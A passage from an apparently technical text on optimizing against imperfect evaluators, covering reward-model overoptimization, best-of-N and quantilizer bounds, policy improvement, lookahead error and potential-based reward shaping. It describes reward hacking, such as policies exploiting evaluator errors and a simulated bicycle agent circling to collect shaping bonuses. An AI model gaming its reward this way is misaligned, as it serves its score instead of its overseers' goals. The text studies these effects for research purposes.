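The second curve is for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, and each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. If the best pool size is 19, for instance, the gain is gone at about 8,000. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$.

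Larger evaluators had a smaller $\beta$, so answers could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger base policy gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so KL doesn't measure optimization equally across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small evaluator's score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

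Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They infer this cause partly by elimination, since noise that meets their assumptions cannot make the gold score fall. Noise with heavier tails might lower it, so the inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the labels. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and an evaluator that learned their choices perfectly would repeat the error.

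### More data and other training methods

The decline also occurs without a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the evaluator learned from $M$ comparisons and the new policy stays within a KL of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

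$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit holds however good the evaluator is. The second comes from the same argument as the bound on the largest error. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Even someone who knew the quality of all the relevant answers could do no better than pick the best one. Moving further than $K \approx \log(pM)$ therefore risks harm with no prospect of a larger gain. Since the KL of best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$, the useful pool size grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

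To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found the best pool size, up to 8,192, for each evaluator. The peak gain was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). It therefore grew slowly, since the 500-fold increase in data over this range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest evaluator, though, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. The theoretical model is also pessimistic in assuming that the evaluator can't use what it learns about one answer to judge another, because neural networks are used mainly for this ability to generalize.

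### Coverage, and a pessimistic alternative

How large a pool should be also depends on how often the base policy produces good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this as coverage. For a better policy $\pi^*$ that one would like to match,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ gives only the good answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, and one answer in 20 is good, then $C = 20$. A smaller number means better coverage. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the evaluator's average squared error on the base policy's answers, and let true rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Once $N$ is large enough compared with $C$, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

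$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\epsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely as under the base policy. If the evaluator's errors are concentrated on the answers whose probability rises most, a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ can become an error of $\sqrt{N}\epsilon$ among the selected answers. For example, an evaluator that is off by 1 on one answer in 400 and otherwise perfect has $\epsilon = 0.05$, so $\sqrt{N}\epsilon$ is 0.1 for $N = 4$ and 1.6 for $N = 1{,}024$.

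Huang and colleagues prove that this growth occurs in some cases. They also prove that even the best choice of $N$ can leave a shortfall proportional to $\epsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-N does almost as well as the best method if $\pi^*$ doesn't have to raise any single answer's probability by a factor much larger than $C$. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition, because $\pi^*$ can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

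Bakshi and Bose derive a similar limit for the candidates actually drawn. If the evaluator's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ across the pool, the largest guaranteed advantage of the top-scoring candidate over the average one is its lead in score minus $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. With normally distributed scores, this guarantee is typically positive only if $\sigma$ is below about 59% of the scores' standard deviation for $N = 4$, 30% for $N = 64$ and 10% for $N = 1{,}024$. These are worst cases, but Bakshi and Bose also observed a decline from $N = 16$ in a robot that chose among sampled actions.

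The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. It aims for the policy

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\cdot\max\left\{0,\ \frac{f(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program draws $N$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor in the formula, stopping at the first one that it accepts. Answers that score below $\lambda$ have no chance. Above it, an answer's factor rises in a straight line with its score and cannot exceed about $R/\beta$, however many answers the program draws. With a suitable $\beta$, the method achieves the best possible dependence on $\epsilon$ and $C$, and a larger $N$ cannot push it below its guaranteed level.

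The pessimistic method helped less in the experiments than the theory might suggest. When the small language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers per question on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, selection by the weakest of four evaluators changed accuracy by −5.6% with best-of-N and +0.9% with the pessimistic method. With the strongest evaluator, the changes were +13.1% and +12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, since Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each task but did not tune $N$. With a good evaluator, selecting from a very large pool can evidently still improve accuracy on problems with clear answers, and a better evaluator made far more difference than a better selection rule.

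### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler safeguard in 2015, called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's possible answers by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, which is the top 10% when $q = 0.1$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A program can approximate this by drawing a large pool of answers and choosing at random from the highest-scoring 10%.

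The guarantee concerns harm that the score misses. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the unknown harm done by answer $y$. A quantilizer gives no answer a probability of more than $\pi_0(y)/q$, because it discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by $1/q$. Therefore

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 answers, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 100. No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Any such rule must give each answer a probability of at most $\pi_0(y)/q$, because all the harm could lie in a single answer that exceeds this cap. The expected score is then highest when the rule gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

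Best-of-N has a bound of the same form, with $N$ in place of $1/q$, because the winner's harm is at most the sum of the harms of $N$ ordinary draws. Unlike that bound, a quantilizer's bound stays the same when the pool grows. In the example with the trick answers, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks the trick 5% of the time in any large pool, and its average quality is about 1.04, slightly better than best-of-N at its peak. With $q = 0.01$ it picks the trick half the time, and its average quality falls to −0.48. The right $q$ depends on how common the trick is, so the bound alone doesn't determine it.

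The bound on a quantilizer's harm is a multiple of the base policy's harm, so it is reassuring only if the base policy is already fairly safe. The bound also doesn't cover the loss of hidden benefits. If ordinary answers have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer may multiply the bad effects and lose the good ones. *When to Use Quantilization* argues that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base policy gives any guarantee. Even where a quantilizer is appropriate, it beats imitation only if fairly common answers score much better than average.

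Repeated choices also weaken the bound, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If harms add up, ten choices with $q = 0.1$ still cause at most ten times the base policy's total harm. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of ten choices, that combination can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing once over complete plans avoids this, but it requires a base policy that can produce a good complete plan.

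### Where the order has to be right

Quantilizing and pessimism limit the damage from a wrong ranking but don't correct it. For best-of-N, the ranking matters most among the base policy's highest-scoring answers. With $N = 1{,}024$, the winner comes from the top-scoring 1/1,024 of the base policy's answers about 63% of the time, so the evaluator has to distinguish good answers from bad ones within that fraction.

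Ordinary training data contain almost no comparisons between answers in that top group. If a developer draws two answers at random, the chance that both belong to it is about one in a million. Even the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, with 300,000 comparisons, would have only about a 25% chance of containing such a pair. The evaluator must therefore order these answers by generalizing from comparisons between more ordinary ones, and its accuracy on a random test set is weak evidence that it can. A developer can check more directly by collecting the winners at several values of $N$ and having people, or a checker independent of the evaluator, judge them.

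## One step of improvement and deeper lookahead with a value estimate

Reranking is a single choice among finished answers. An agent that uses an evaluator to pick each action chooses many times in an episode, and each choice affects which states it reaches later. If the score is the Q-function of the agent's current policy, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that switching to the highest-scoring action in every state never lowers the agent's expected return.

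### The policy improvement theorem

Let $\pi$ be the current policy, and let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest $Q_\pi$ in each state. Then $V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$ in every state $s$. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves this with operators, but there is also a more direct proof. $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ might take, and the highest Q-value is at least as large as the average. Therefore

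$$V_\pi(s) \le Q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0 + \gamma V_\pi(s_1)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the return from following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards. The same inequality holds at $s_1$, so

$$V_\pi(s) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V_\pi(s_2)\big]$$

and so on. Each repetition hands one more step to $\pi'$ without lowering the expected return. With bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, the leftover term $\gamma^k V_\pi(s_k)$ shrinks to zero, which leaves $V_{\pi'}(s)$.

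The new policy doesn't need to take the best action everywhere. If $J$ is the expected return from the starting states, then for any two policies

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

On average, $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$, so every value except the first cancels in the discounted sum. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, conclude that a new policy can make some bad choices without performing worse than the old one, as long as its average advantage is not negative. This average is taken over states the new policy visits, but an evaluator has usually learned from states the old policy visited.

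The theorem covers one step of improvement, because $Q_\pi$ describes what happens if the agent returns to its old policy after the action. Suppose an agent can go left, which ends the episode with a reward of 5, or right, to a second fork where one branch gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. The old policy takes the good branch one time in five, so going right has a Q-value of 2. The greedy policy takes the good branch at the second fork but still goes left at the first, for a return of 5. Acting greedily on the old Q-function again changes nothing, and going right gets its correct value of 10 only after someone estimates a new Q-function for the new policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that acting greedily on $Q_\pi$ is the best change in a single state, if the old policy continues everywhere else and the agent can't return to that state. This result doesn't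 cover the best change in the example, which changes the policy at both forks at once.

Bhandari and colleagues applied one step of improvement to language-model agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, one model proposed $N$ actions and a second model picked the one it judged most likely to make progress, which the agent then executed. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate of the smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 47.5% to 52.8% for $N = 4$ and 55.2% for $N = 8$. The success rate of the larger K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9% for $N = 4$ and 76.7% for $N = 8$. The agents needed 40 to 50% fewer turns, but the two models together produced about four to nine times as many tokens. The experiment is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because nobody measured the advantages of the chosen actions. The second model was also more capable than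 the first, so it may have contributed knowledge that an evaluator trained on the agent's own attempts would lack.

### One step or several from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Unlike an agent that can keep acting, it can't collect fresh data after each improvement, so it has to estimate the values of each new policy from the old policy's data. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested whether improvement steps after the first are worth taking under these conditions.

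Brandfonbrener and colleagues used D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. Its "medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy and its "random" ones from a policy that acts at random. The one-step method estimates the Q-function of the policy that made the recordings, then trains a new policy to maximize it, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour. The multi-step method repeats both stages, training each to convergence. The iterative method, which resembles most earlier work, alternates between small updates to the Q-function and small updates to the policy. They tried six settings for each method and averaged the results over ten training runs. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

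| Recordings | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

An even simpler one-step method, best-of-N over single actions, also did well. It samples N actions from an imitation of the recorded policy and picks the one with the highest Q-value. On hopper-medium it scored 69.7, compared with 49.8 for the imitation alone and 58.8 for the best iterative result reported in earlier work.

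Brandfonbrener and colleagues name two causes of the longer methods' failures. The first is distribution shift. As a policy moves further from the recorded one, fewer recordings are relevant to what it does, and the estimates of its values get worse. To check this, they took policies from different points in training and estimated their values from scratch on separate recordings. The squared error tended to grow with the KL divergence from the recorded policy.

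The second cause, iterative error exploitation, comes from using the same recordings in every round. Suppose that the data lead to an error $e(s,a)$ in each step of the estimate, and that this error is the same whichever policy the program evaluates. The estimated Q-function is then

$$\hat Q_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The errors act as an extra reward. Each round of improvement moves the policy towards actions with positive errors, and the next evaluation adds up those errors along the new policy's path. The one-step method adds them up along the recorded policy's path, where data are plentiful and the errors small. Real errors differ between policies, but the argument still holds if they are strongly correlated. The evidence for this cause is fairly direct. The Q-functions from training overestimated values. The squared error of Q-functions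 fitted to independent recordings also grew, but without the same upward bias.

The iterative method did better when the recordings came from a random policy. Random behaviour covers many actions, which keeps the errors small, but a random policy makes poor use of a good position, so its Q-function contains little information about what a better policy could achieve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then mixed recordings of a medium-quality policy into the random ones for the halfcheetah, and surprisingly few were enough for the one-step method to do better. They had no theory to predict how many it would take.

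Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat one-step methods as a separate class that avoids distribution shift instead of correcting for it. They also give a reason for taking more than one step, which is that a program may need to join good parts of different recordings into behaviour that no single recording contains. Late in 2021, Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine reported that one-step improvement almost never reached the goal in the benchmark's larger mazes, which require such joining. Their own method did much better by repeating the value updates while using only actions that occur in the recordings. This suggests that the danger comes mainly from trusting values for unrecorded actions, and less from repeating the updates.

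### A bound for looking several steps ahead

If an agent can predict rewards and next states, it has an alternative to repeated improvement. It can compare plans of $h$ actions by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h \hat V(s_h)$$

then take the first action of the best plan and search again from the next state. The estimate $\hat V$ stands in for everything beyond the horizon, as a potential can when shaping a reward.

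How much can the agent lose if the predictions are exact and $\hat V$ is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state? Define one step of perfect lookahead on any value function $W$ as

$$(TW)(s) = \max_a\big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]\big\}$$

If $W$ is off by at most $\xi$, then $TW$ is off by at most $\gamma\xi$, because the discount multiplies the error and taking a maximum cannot enlarge it. Searching $h$ steps ahead is the same as acting greedily on $W = T^{h-1}\hat V$, whose error is at most $\xi = \gamma^{h-1}\epsilon$.

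Let $L$ be the agent's largest loss compared with optimal play, over all starting states. At each step, the agent may overrate the action that it takes by $\gamma\xi$ and underrate the best action by the same amount, so its choice costs at most $2\gamma\xi$. From the next state onward it loses at most $L$ again, discounted once. Therefore $L \le 2\gamma\xi + \gamma L$, and

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^h\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

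The case $h = 1$ is a standard lemma, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) uses to analyse planners with learned values.

The middle column of the table gives the bound for $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a value error of 1. The last column is for an agent that follows each plan for all $h$ steps before it searches again.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest loss, searching at every step | Largest loss, finishing each plan |
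|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The values lie between 0 and 20, so no policy can lose more than 20, and the middle column is uninformative until $h = 14$. The last column is much lower because an agent that finishes its plans can make the harmful mistake only once every $h$ steps, rather than at every step like an agent that searches each time. The formula for the last column is $2\gamma^h\epsilon/(1-\gamma^h)$. The theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) is of this kind, and its proof does not cover searching again at every step, although many planners do that.

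The difference can appear in actual results, not only in the proofs. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studied agents that decide which questions to ask before they act. He proved that deeper search cannot lower the value of the best plan, but it can lead to a worse result when the agent replans after every answer.

The middle column gives an upper bound on the loss. This bound falls steadily with depth, but the actual loss can still rise. The bound depends on a limit to the value error in every state, exact predictions, and a search that finds the best plan.

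### Values that are accurate only in familiar states

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) gave Atari agents an exact simulator of their games. The agents had been trained with Rainbow, a method that learns a Q-function, and played at a superhuman level. Searching every sequence of actions to a fixed depth, then using the learned values to evaluate the final states, often made them play worse. In some games their scores fell to those of a random player. Searching one step ahead caused the largest drop.

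In one frame of *Breakout*, the ball is falling and the agent should move left. The agent's Q-values for the current state correctly favour left. But the agent is about to lose, so the state after moving left has a low value, which the agent estimates accurately because it has often been in such states. It has rarely visited the states that follow the other actions, and it overestimates their values. A one-step search compares the estimated values of these next states and moves right.

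Other measurements fit this explanation. The Bellman error is the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value one step later. For actions the agent would not have taken, this error was 1.5 times as large in *Breakout* and twice as large in *Frostbite*. The one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in 18% of states in *Breakout* and about 2% in *Frostbite*.

The cause is the selection effect that inflates the winning score in reranking, made worse by errors of unequal size. Hallak and colleagues assume normally distributed errors, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ at the end of paths that begin with the agent's usual action and a larger $\sigma_e$ elsewhere. With $A$ actions and depth $d$, the best path that begins with another action gains an unearned advantage of about

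$$\gamma^d\Big[\sqrt{2\log A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_e-\sigma_o)\Big]$$

*Frostbite* has 18 actions. At depth 2, before discounting, the advantage is about 1.0 if both standard deviations are 1 and 3.9 if $\sigma_e$ is 2, so unequal errors account for most of the larger advantage.

Hallak and colleagues subtract this amount from every action except the usual one, using Bellman errors to estimate the standard deviations. With the correction, scores rose with depth in all the games they tested, though they tuned the size of the correction. At depth 4, scores were often more than double the original agent's, and about five times as high in *BeamRider*. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, because a single step did the most harm, whereas with the usual discount for such agents, 0.99, the unearned advantage keeps growing until a depth of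 about 50.

The bound on lookahead still holds in these games. Its $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any state the search can reach, and for these agents that error was apparently too large for the bound to rule anything out. The original agents did well without accurate values in unfamiliar states because they only compared actions in familiar ones. Training with the search removes much of the mismatch because the agent then learns from the states the search leads it to. When Hallak and colleagues trained new agents this way, the score in *Asteroids* rose from 2,093 at depth 1 to 17,929 at depth 4. The scores in *Breakout* were less regular, at 385, 581, 420 and 620 for depths 1 to 4.

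### Deeper search in games with an opponent

In a two-player game, the program assumes that each side picks its best move, so it takes the maximum value at its own turns and the minimum at the opponent's. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that in simple mathematical models of games, this minimax search becomes less reliable the deeper it goes. The effect became known as game-tree pathology.

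A small model shows how it arises. Every position offers two moves and is won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. If the share $p$ of won positions is the same at every level, and neighbouring positions are independent, then $p = 1 - p^2$, so $p$ is about 0.618.

Now suppose the evaluator mislabels 5% of the positions where the search stops. One level up, a lost position looks won if either of its two successors is mislabelled, which happens 9.75% of the time. Many won positions have only one winning move, and those look lost if the evaluator mislabels the position that move leads to. On average, each level multiplies a small error rate by $2p$, or about 1.24. The error rate grows from 5% to 7.3% after two levels, 10.6% after four and 14.9% after six.

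This is consistent with the bound, which depends on how large the errors are, not how often they occur. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, a single mislabelled position makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1, the largest possible error. The model also has no discount, so a distant error counts as much as a near one.

Real chess programs play better when they search deeper. Nau traced part of the difference between real games and the simple models to the similarity of neighbouring positions, which the models leave out. Judea Pearl showed in 1983 that games which can end early avoid the pathology, because the program scores a finished game without error. An evaluator that becomes more accurate later in the game could also help, but in the small model its error rate would have to fall by about a third with each pair of moves just to keep deeper search from making play worse.

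### Errors in the rewards and the dynamics

So far the search has had exact rewards and an exact simulator. If a learned evaluator supplies the rewards, with an error of up to $\eta$ per step, the score of a plan can be off by

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^h\epsilon = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^h\Big(\epsilon - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

and the bound on the agent's loss is this amount times $2/(1-\gamma)$. Deeper search lowers the bound only if $\epsilon$ is larger than $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value error has to be more than 20 times the reward error. If the value error is 1 and the reward error 0.1, the possible error in a plan's score grows from 1.05 with one step of lookahead to 1.40 with ten. An agent with a decent value function and a mediocre reward function may therefore do best with a short search.

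Errors in the agent's dynamics model, which predicts the next state, can grow faster because one wrong prediction affects every later reward. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves that over $H$ steps without discounting, the estimated value of a policy can be off by $H(H-1)/2$ times the error in a single prediction, which is 45 times for 10 steps and 190 times for 20.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether such errors can reverse the order of two policies, so that the model favours the one that is worse in reality. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, the paper proves, such a pair exists unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does or treats them all as equal. This remains true among policies that are nearly optimal. Many of these reversals may be tiny, so the paper also asks how long the horizon can be before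 large ones become possible. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the true next-state probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\epsilon$ each, in opposite directions, as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most the safe horizon

$$H(\epsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\epsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\epsilon)^2 + 4\epsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

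Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated size of a reversal, not a value error. Solving for it gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta + H - 1}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the model might reverse differences in return of up to 0.83 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, 3.2 out of 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$, and almost 50 out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The result is tight, so no better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. But $\delta$ is the model's largest single prediction error, and a learned model may be badly wrong about some action that no sensible plan includes. The safe horizon is then close to one step, even if longer plans would work well in practice.

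Limited data are another reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the task has. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) likens planning with a high discount factor to fitting a statistical model with too many parameters. For a known reward function, the paper counts the policies that could be optimal under at least one set of dynamics. With a discount factor of 0, there is normally only one such policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As the discount factor increases, the set grows until it includes almost every policy. A planner that searches more policies is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

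Their bound on the loss has two terms. If the task's own discount factor is $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the first is

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

the price of planning with a smaller $\gamma$. The second, the price of the inaccurate model, grows with $\gamma$ and with the number of possible policies, and shrinks with the amount of data. The bound is far too loose for setting $\gamma$. For a task discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.9, the first term alone is 90 out of a possible 100. The experiments are more convincing. On 1,000 small random problems with a task discount of 0.99, the best planning discount was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as Jiang and colleagues supplied more data.

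Shallow planning loses value even when the model is accurate, and how much it loses depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties that limit this loss, some of which depend only on the rewards and others only on the dynamics.

### Searches that don't finish, and how to choose a depth

An exact model doesn't help much if the program lacks the time to find the best plan. Jiang and colleagues tested this with UCT, a method that samples possible futures and returns more often to the promising ones. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, they allowed 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision. An intermediate search depth did best at all three settings, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A deeper search spreads the same number of samples over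 many more possible futures, so the program estimates each one less accurately.

How a program handles an interrupted search can matter even more. In one of Sengupta's experiments, a search three questions deep with limited computation scored 38 percentage points below a search two questions deep. Whenever the program ran out of time before fully evaluating any three-question plan, it fell back on the one-question decision. Sengupta changed it to complete the two-question search first and keep that result unless a completed three-question plan beat it. After that, the deeper search never did worse than the two-question search.

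Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a planning discount from limited data. They fitted a model to two thirds of the data, planned in it with several discount factors, and evaluated the resulting policies in a model fitted to the remaining third. Over a range of dataset sizes, this came close to the best fixed discount for each size. The evaluation is somewhat biased, because a model fitted to few observations makes the environment look more predictable than it is, which can favour short-sighted policies. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the planning depth by state. Its method learns how much prediction error accumulates around each state and plans less far ahead where the error is large.

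## Adding a learned score as a potential

A search uses an evaluator's score when the agent acts. Training can also use the score, by adding a bonus for progress to the reward. The obvious bonus rewards every step in the right direction, but it can fail badly.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because on every lap it was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not punished for riding back.

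Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If each move forward, except the one into the goal, also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without a discount, the agent does better to go back and forth forever than to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because the pair of moves then earns −2, as it would without bonuses.

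### The theorem and its proof

The repair is one case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in the paper that Klassen's slides explain. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add this bonus to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential can be any function of the state, including the output of a learned evaluator. Adding the bonus does not change which policies are optimal.

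To prove this, add up the discounted bonuses along an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If terminal states have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, as long as $\gamma < 1$ and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses therefore have the same total for all episodes from $s_0$, whatever the agent does. The same sum, started from any state and action, gives

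$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where the prime marks values with the bonus. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in $s$, the order of the actions does not change. Klassen points out that these equations hold for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose shaped return is within 0.1 of the best has a true return within 0.1 of the best.

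Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus without this form can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment. To see why in the undiscounted case, suppose that two routes lead from one state to another and that their total bonuses differ by 2. If the true rewards make the route with the smaller bonus better by 1, the agent takes the wrong route. A bonus that is safe for all rewards must therefore have the same total along every route between the same two states. If $\Phi(s)$ is the total from a fixed reference state to $s$, then the bonus for a single step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the potential form.

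Bonuses that don't come from a potential may still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a penalty for idling cannot come from any potential, because with $\gamma = 1$ a potential gives a bonus of zero to any step that stays in the same state. The penalty is harmless there because idling never helps, but in a building it might make an agent climb the stairs when it should wait for the lift. The necessity result assumes that the transition probabilities can be anything, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* state. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. This set is larger, but checking whether a bonus belongs to it generally requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a developer who knows that has little need for a bonus.

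### A perfect potential and a head start

In the corridor, take $V^*$ as the potential: 8 in cell 1, 9 in cell 2 and 0 at the goal.

| Cell | Action | Reward | Bonus | Shaped reward | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | −1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | idle | −1 | 8 − 8 = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | forward | 9 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | idle | −1 | 9 − 9 = 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns agree because, on average, $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage. An agent can therefore choose the best action by comparing immediate shaped rewards. If the bonus were $V^*(s')$ alone, idling in cell 2 would earn −1 + 9 = 8 each time, and the agent would stay there, as it does when it maximizes summed $Q^*$. Subtracting the potential of the current state removes that incentive. The value function of any other policy can also serve as a potential, so the optimal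 policy stays optimal when the reward is the true advantage of any policy.

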